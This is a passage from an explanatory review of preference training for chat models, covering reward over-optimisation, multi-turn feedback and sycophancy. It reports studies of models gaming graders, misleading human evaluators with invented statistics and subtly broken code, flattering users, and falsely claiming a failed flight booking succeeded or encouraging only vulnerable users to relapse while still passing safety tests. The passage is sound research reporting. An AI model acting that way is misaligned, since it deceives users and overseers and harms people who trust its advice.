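The first few rounds therefore help most. This result assumes, without a test, that α and β stay the same from round to round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran the experiment, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original model instead of the latest policy, which gives up some flexibility but also discards any flaws the policy has learned.

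Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately. The system might use their lowest score for each answer, so that an answer scores well only if every model rates it highly. This turns Anthropic's split-data test into a training method, and it has the same weakness, since all the models can be wrong in the same way. Aouad and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that they don't eliminate it.

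Developers can also limit how much a very high score is worth. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), the reward is

σ(score of the answer − score of a reference answer)

averaged over several reference answers to the same prompt. This is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the new answer to the reference, so it can't exceed 1. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. The policy has little to gain from the extreme scores where the reward model is least reliable. It has more to gain from improving its weak answers. The same change would do nothing for plain reranking, since it leaves the order of the candidates as it was, and it can't correct a reward model that already overrates a common kind of answer.

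### Policies that track the grader

All of these remedies treat over-optimisation as unintentional. Gao and colleagues noted in 2022 that their laws don't cover a policy that actively manipulates the reward model, because their models weren't capable of it, and that the laws might not hold for models that are.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a step in that direction. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where a grader is whatever scores its output. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike when the grader rewards what the developers want.

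To separate them, the researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders value honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

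| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though more strongly in some tests than in others. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's side from 33 to 86 points.

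These experiments concern coding and similar tasks, not conversations scored by a model of human preferences. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in such tasks and still rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat, so the evidence about dialogue agents is indirect. If dialogue agents develop the same tendency, fresh comparisons may not remove it, because the answers of a policy that correctly works out what raters will reward also win the new comparisons, which leaves training nothing to correct.

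## Judging one reply or the whole conversation

Raters for Sparrow and for Anthropic's assistant chose the best next reply in an unfinished conversation, which is a turn-level preference. A conversation-level preference is a choice between two whole conversations that start from the same request. The two can differ because a reply affects what the user says next and what the agent can then do for them.

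### A guess and a clarifying question

Suppose a user asks, "When does the last train to Newport leave?" There is a Newport in Wales and another in Essex. Suppose also that 60% of the people who ask this mean the Welsh one. The agent can guess and give the time for Wales, or it can ask which Newport the user means.

A rater who sees only the request and the two replies may well choose the guess, because it looks complete and the question contains no information. If most raters do this, the reward model will score the guess higher, and training will make the agent guess more often.

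The result changes if we follow both conversations to the end. Suppose the user gains 10 points for getting the right time, loses 1 for answering the agent's question, and loses 2 for correcting a wrong guess.

| The user | Share of users | Value after a guess | Value after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means Wales | 60% | 10 | 9 |
| Means Essex and corrects the agent | 20% | 8 | 9 |
| Means Essex and doesn't notice the mistake | 20% | 0 | 9 |
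| Average | | 7.6 | 9.0 |

The clarifying question loses when raters compare single replies, but it leads to the better outcome in this case. If more than five in six users meant Wales, guessing would be better on average.

Comparing whole conversations doesn't automatically solve the problem either. If each user could see both versions of their own conversation, the 60% who meant Wales would pick the one where the assistant guessed, since it saved them a message. Users would again choose the version with the question less often, because a choice doesn't record how much was at stake for the people who missed their train.

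### Why the early systems judged single replies

Turn-level comparisons take much less work per label. Anthropic collected about four comparisons per conversation, so two conversations gave about eight turn-level labels. Choosing between the two conversations as wholes would have given only one, and that choice would have taken longer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that comparing two long conversations with subtle differences in several places is far more demanding than comparing two replies. As a result, most of the pairs in widely used datasets, including Anthropic's, are single-turn or differ only in the last turn.

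A conversation-level label is also harder to learn from. If a rater prefers one ten-turn conversation to another, the choice doesn't show which turns made the difference. Working this out is called credit assignment.

The third obstacle is that somebody has to play the user. Candidates for the next turn all follow the same transcript, so a rater can compare them without anyone continuing the conversation. To see how the conversation would go after each candidate, someone has to respond to each one as the user, and those responses will differ. A worker could do this for a few pairs, but not for the hundreds of thousands of replies that a policy writes during reinforcement learning.

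Sparrow's training rewarded a search query as soon as Sparrow wrote it, regardless of the answer it led to. Self-play gave Sparrow a wider range of conversations to practise on, but the training still didn't reward a clarifying question for making a better answer possible in the next turn.

More recent systems can reward both the steps and the result. *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* defines rewards for single steps of a web search and for the complete search. A critic model checks each step for sound logic, correct tool use and new information, and training either excludes failed steps or gives them a negative reward.

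### Showing raters where a question leads

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that turn-level comparisons were one reason why language models so rarely ask questions. They proposed a procedure that looks one exchange further ahead:

1. Several raters get the same request and a set of candidate replies, some of which are clarifying questions.
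2. Each rater answers the questions according to what they take the request to mean.
3. The model writes a final answer for each rater.
4. Each rater judges whether that answer is the one they wanted.
5. The reply that satisfied the most raters wins, and a direct answer wins ties.

In the Newport example, the question would satisfy every rater and the guess only 60% of them, so the question would win. Counting satisfied raters avoids the problem with asking each one which conversation they preferred. The rule for ties discourages unnecessary questions.

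Zhang and colleagues designed this procedure for people but tested it with simulated ones. They used short factual questions for which human annotators had already recorded one or more acceptable answers, and treated each answer as a separate user who wanted it. A language model wrote each user's reply to the clarifying question. The table shows how well the final answers of a system based on Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, matched the accepted ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 (the F1 score):

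| System | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, then trained with a turn-level reward model | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, then trained on the final answers | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Asks or answers, trained on the final answers | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

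Although the turn-level reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons, it didn't help this system ask better questions (it helped somewhat with Llama 2). Judging questions by the answers they led to raised the score by five points.

The improvement on *clear* questions is suspicious, though, because these questions have only one accepted answer and should need little clarification. Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking can help a model find the right answer even then. But their simulated user had access to the answer, and its replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers discarded any that stated the answer. The system that could choose whether to ask did so 57% of the time, and it lost much of the gain.

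### Preferences between whole conversations

In most research in 2024, feedback still covered one turn at a time. Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, extended the method to complete conversations. Their reasoning is similar to that in the Newport example. Raters can't tell whether asking for details is better than answering until they see how the user responds and what the agent does with the response.

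The researchers tested this with a teacher who has to explain a topic to a student. The student prefers to learn in a certain way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher doesn't know this preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations, which the researchers used to train two small models, one for each role. Gemini then compared pairs of complete conversations, and a preference model learned to predict Gemini's choices.

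During training, the teacher holds two conversations on the same topic, and the preference model estimates the chance that one would be preferred to the other. To assign credit to individual turns, a second network uses the conversation so far to predict how well it will turn out. If the prediction rises after one of the teacher's turns, training makes that turn more probable, even though the only reward comes at the end.

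The comparison system used turn-level preferences, with Gemini asked to judge each reply by its effect on the whole conversation. Gemini preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations in 72% of comparisons when the model had 770 million parameters, and in more than 90% when it had 3 billion. Asking a judge to predict how a reply would affect the conversation was therefore a poor substitute for having it read the whole conversation.

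Part of this advantage came from the training algorithm. When the researchers used an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model for whole conversations, the figures were 55% and 82%. No people took part in the labelling or the final comparison, and Shani and colleagues say their goal here was to match Gemini's preferences. The experiment is good evidence that training on whole conversations can work, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the result.

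### Simulated users

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, kept the reward for each reply but based it on what happens afterwards. For every candidate reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − length cost + interactivity

Task success is scored by comparing the final product with a reference, for example by running code against tests. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge rates interactivity between 0 and 1. The simulated user has a goal that the agent can learn only through the conversation.

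In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A writes the function, but also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user had not asked for. Reply B first asks about the user's requirements. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred A because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since A was wrong and B had not answered yet. When the researchers simulated two or three further turns, B scored much higher because it led to a correct function.

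Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with these rewards, then had 201 people write a document with the help of one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. It also saved time compared with a version that was only prompted to ask questions. One participant complained that the prompted version asked "the same questions over and over".

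The trained model also asks too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. In the user study, a participant reported that it asked for information they had already given.

### Reward models for several turns

A reward model that takes a whole conversation as input still won't learn to judge the whole conversation if the two conversations in each training pair differ only at the end. *MUSIC* describes a way to make pairs that differ across multiple turns, without human labels. It continues the opening of a real conversation in two branches, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing both the user and the assistant. In one branch, the system alters each user message before the assistant sees it, so the reply doesn't quite fit the original message,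 which is the one kept in the transcript. After up to five turns, this branch is labeled the worse of the two.

The researchers added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They then used it to rerank two, four or eight candidates at each of three turns. Gemini chose the resulting conversations more often than those selected by a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the margin generally grew with the number of candidates. Gemini had also written the extra pairs, so the new reward model may partly have learned Gemini's criteria for a bad conversation.

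In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pairs for spoken dialogue in a similar way. In most pairs, a recording of a human conversation is preferred to a synthetic version of the same words. Their reward model picked the human version 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also worked better when it averaged its internal representation over the whole conversation than when it used only the last token, as most reward models do. This suggests that the information needed to judge a long conversation is spread across it.

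Both methods decide the winner in advance, so they can only teach differences that the developers thought to create. A simpler method judges one reply at a time but shows the reward model everything that came before. Training with a pairwise reward model that sees the full history raised *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* from 47.7 to 55.1 on Multi-Challenge, a test of multi-turn conversations. Its developers didn't measure how much of the gain came from including the history.

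### The user's next message as feedback

Users often react to a reply in their next message, for example by pointing out a mistake, repeating an instruction or asking for something shorter. These messages cost nothing to collect, and they come from the person who wanted the help.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such messages into a training signal without a reward model. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user repeats that they wanted one word. The system now calculates the probability of each token in the original reply twice, once as before and once with the complaint included in the input. The signal for each token is

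log π(token | conversation, complaint) − log π(token | conversation)

If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.06 with it, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes that comma less likely. The word "YES" would keep roughly the same probability, so training would barely change it. This signal can therefore show where in the reply the mistake is, while an ordinary comparison applies to the whole reply.

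The method depends on users saying what went wrong, and many don't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback in two large collections of real chats. Training on what users had said, and not just on whether they were pleased, improved answers to short test questions written by researchers, but not to longer and more complex ones. A user who stops writing is even harder to interpret, since they may have got what they needed or given up. Thanks can also be misleading, since users in the Newport example who don't notice the mistake would probably still thank the assistant.

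### How models hold up over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a user explains a task gradually. They split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One instruction is a word problem about how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

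Across six kinds of task, 15 models performed on average 39% worse when they got an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they got it all at once. Models that received all the pieces together in a list kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction wasn't the cause. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran ten conversations for each instruction, and the best results fell by only 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled.

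Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier attempts. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn helped only a little. GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it received the full instruction at once.

Newer models do better but still lose accuracy. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10–20%. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) then made the test harder by having users change details and switch tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 99% to 80.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy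 on software engineering fell only from 86% to 84%.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute to its failures. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, they replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the new answer was right in 51% of the conversations that had failed, but wrong in 15% of those that had succeeded. The change helped most when the model had to call software tools, and it made programming worse, presumably because earlier drafts of code are useful. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop in score when it received a task in pieces, about 14 points out of 100.

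The most recent result comes from *ToolTurns* (November 2026), which tests agents that use tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because the AI judge didn't have the tool results from earlier requests and could have marked correctly reused information as made up.

GPT-5 also did worse on follow-up questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions. Its score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. Single-turn tests still give some indication of how models behave in longer conversations. When *EUDAIMONIA* ranked 15 models by how often they broke its rules, the ranking on opening turns had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking in longer conversations. Two older Claude models were exceptions, ranking fifth and sixth on opening turns but 11th and 14th in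 longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more as the conversation went on.

None of these studies shows that turn-level preferences caused the losses. We would expect an agent to answer too early if its raters preferred complete-looking replies, but the habit could also come from training mostly on single, fully specified tasks. The problem seems fairly easy to reduce with the right training. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to wait for the whole task, then answer as it would have answered the full instruction. Its accuracy on tasks revealed in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

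### Simulated users, scarce labels and unseen outcomes

The obvious objection to much of this work is that simulated users, unlike many real people, are patient, answer every question, and know what they want. In the Newport example, the clarifying question is worth 9 points only if everyone answers it. If about 16% of users left instead and got nothing, guessing would be just as good. An agent trained with patient users will therefore learn to ask too many questions, and Wu and colleagues' model did ask too many.

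AI models also misjudge what particular people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even AI judges that could see a user's stored memories chose answers that drew on them much more often than the user did.

There are two good replies. The first is that Wu and colleagues trained with simulated users but tested with real ones, who were more satisfied and finished sooner. Testing with real users is the right kind of check, although this test covered only document writing by paid participants. The second reply, which applies to tests of how models perform, comes from Laban and colleagues. They argue that their cooperative simulated user, which always supplies all the necessary information in the end, probably makes the losses look smaller than they are with real people.

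Rating whole conversations also yields few labels for the effort. Developers can avoid this problem when a task has a known answer. Tack and colleagues take an existing problem with an automatic check and invent earlier turns that lead up to it, so the check can score the last reply without raters. *Found in Conversation* similarly uses the model's own answers to instructions given in full. Neither approach works for a wedding speech or advice about a quarrel, where someone still has to read the conversation and judge it.

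The hardest problem is that much of what matters happens after the chat ends. A rater who reads the whole conversation may see the user thank the agent for directions, but cannot see that they led to the wrong station. For some tasks, developers can solve this by running the code or checking the sum. For others, they could ask users days later whether the advice had worked, or look for complaints in later conversations. But few people would reply, and many other things would have affected the result by then. Relying on users' later approval would also give an agent more opportunity to manipulate them, so judging over a longer period helps only if the final judgement is sound.

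## When the preferred answer is not the useful one

Training on comparisons should make an agent more helpful if the following argument holds:

1. Raters can tell which of two answers would serve the user better.
2. They choose that answer because it would serve the user better.
3. The reward model learns to predict their choices.
4. An agent that earns higher scores is therefore more useful.

Earlier sections dealt with reward models that predict raters' choices badly. Even a perfect reward model would only predict what raters choose, so the case for training on their comparisons also depends on raters recognising the better answer and choosing it for that reason. They often do, but when they don't, training can turn a small bias in their choices into a strong habit in the agent.

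### Errors that raters miss

Anthropic's reward model scored a wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The wrong answer looks well researched, and begins with a claim that the information came from a government website. It then gives each state as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, which leaves out the two for its senators. It also puts the number of electoral votes needed to win at 250 instead of 270. People who have to ask how elections work probably wouldn't spot these mistakes, though someone who knows the system would.

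In that case the reward model made the mistake, but Anthropic's workers made similar mistakes when they chose replies with dead links. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected their workers to do much fact-checking, but they call such a link probably one of the simplest "lies" to debunk, since checking it takes one click.

If raters miss some errors, training could teach a model to make more errors of that kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged the models' answers to 250 problems per task, from before and after reinforcement learning.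 Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer about a passage, while 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

The passage model was trained with either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, or a general one, trained on votes in Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

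| | Passages, specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that evaluators accepted, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators accepted more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. Readers who judged the model trained with the specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

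The evaluators' comments help explain why. Before training, the passage model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, because they used irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, they were consistent and backed by invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for first. Its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

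Reading 5,000 tokens carefully takes most people much longer than three minutes, so the passage readers had to rely on the model's argument more than a careful rater would. The models were also small by today's standards. But many real raters work quickly too, and when Wen and colleagues trained the same models to give correct answers as a control, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself.

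### Length and format

Raters may also recognise the better answer but base their choice partly on something else. Length is the best-studied example. A longer answer can be more useful because it contains more information, or it can just look more thorough.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained models on three sets of comparisons, including WebGPT's. On the WebGPT data, reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens and also raised the answers' scores. To see how much of the gain in score came from length, they grouped answers of similar length and compared scores within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained on the WebGPT data, compared with 27% on a set of multi-turn conversations and 53% on technical questions.

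They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The formula scores an answer by its length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and one of 78 tokens earns 0.5. AI judges standing in for raters preferred answers from a model trained with this formula to those from the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On the multi-turn conversations, the formula did slightly better than the reward model, with 64% against 63%.

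Training with the formula must have improved something besides length, so the results don't show that reward models learn only length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of WebGPT comparisons, even though those answers were longer on average than those from the model trained with the formula (141 tokens against 118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible, because it discourages filling space with repetition and may have pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. They also warn that their AI judges may favour long answers.

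More recent work suggests that length alone explains less of people's choices. Oprea and Bâra looked for this kind of bias in Anthropic's comparisons and found that length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt each had only a weak effect. The effects were larger in combination, which makes sense, since raters might like a long explanation but not a long refusal. Format can matter too. In the data-analysis arena described earlier, reports with more figures and tables tended to win. In the search arena, answers with more citations tended to win, whether or not the citations were relevant.

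### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A model's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

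To find out whether human choices encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the workers' choices from these labels. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and workers also favoured truthful replies.

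Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies that either agreed with or corrected a user who believed each one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply won 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and the raters couldn't look anything up.

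These people weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no beliefs to defend in the conversation. Not knowing the answer better explains their mistakes. In real comparisons, it is often hard to tell whether a rater chose an agreeable answer because they liked the agreement or because they didn't know the answer was wrong.

Agreement can also be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it. (In tests, the grader matched people's judgements about 92% of the time.) They applied it to Anthropic's comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable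 than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

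Raters prefer agreement only weakly overall, and much of that preference concerns claims that deserve agreement, so it is too simple to say that raters like flattery. But Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement on moral and interpersonal claims where the user was wrong, which is where flattery could do the most damage. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that even well-deserved agreement could teach a reward model to associate agreeing with being chosen. If most users in the data are right, a model that always agrees will usually match the raters.

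### How training magnifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. They start from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which a lower penalty weight λ lets the policy move further towards high scores.

Suppose a user says that vitamin C cures colds, and every answer either agrees or corrects the user. If all the agreeing answers have one score and all the corrections another, then

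odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(gap/λ)

where the gap is the agreeing answers' score minus the corrections' score. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a gap of only 0.2.

| KL weight λ | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
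| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 93% |

Raters were almost evenly divided, but the most heavily trained policy agrees nearly every time. How often a trained policy agrees also depends on the starting model. If the starting model had agreed 1% of the time, a λ of 0.2 would have raised that to only 2.7%.

When answers of each kind vary in quality, sycophancy rises if the average of e^(score/λ) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose all corrections score 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the rest are persuasive enough to score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. With light training (λ = 2), agreement falls from 20% to 17% of answers. With heavier training (λ = 0.5), it rises to 58%, because the policy now favours the persuasive agreeing answers.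 A developer who checked only the results of light training would think sycophancy was declining.

Shapira and colleagues tested the idea with public reward models. They generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each of a set of factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Reranking by score made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

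This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against Claude 2's reward model. Picking the answer the reward model scored highest, from up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must contribute too.

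The theory is also relevant to the earlier worry that people who judge answers to their own messages will favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training on such judgements makes models more sycophantic, because the raters may hold the misconceptions in their messages.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published, says the company had wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive but focused too much on short-term feedback. The resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

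The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. OpenAI trains its models with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

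A thumbs-up has most of the weaknesses described so far, and users usually give it before they have had a chance to act on the advice. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can also favour more agreeable answers.

The checks before release relied on similar judgements. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

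The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up signal, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The failure of the user trial is better established. If the reward and the final test both measure whether people like an answer, the test can't show when people like an answer that isn't useful.

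### What sycophantic advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, that flattery affects how people see their own behaviour. It may therefore matter more than if users enjoyed it and then ignored it.

Researchers measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

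The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to a critical one. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

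Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A model trained on these ratings would learn to give advice that makes people less willing to repair their relationships.

The experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the difference could come from the criticism. They also measured what people intended to do after one conversation rather than what they then did. In the real conflicts, no outside group had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The case that sycophantic advice is bad is therefore stronger for the imagined disputes.

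People who describe a painful conflict may need support, but an agent can apparently be kind to them without telling them they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from content in one experiment, and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how people judged their own behaviour.

### Training directly on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen if developers relied much more heavily on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

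In one setting, the agent tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. This works because users can't tell whether the answer is true. In another setting, users tell a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and reward it for encouraging them, even though they know exactly what it is saying.

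Not everyone would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of users who would. Even when these were just 2% of users, the agent learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would probably miss this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

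The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the agent's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having an AI judge remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though in some cases the agent learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judge didn't catch.

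Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiments don't show how often real users would reward this behaviour. But they show that an agent can learn it even if only a small group of users reward it, because training can teach the agent to treat users differently.

### In defence of preference training

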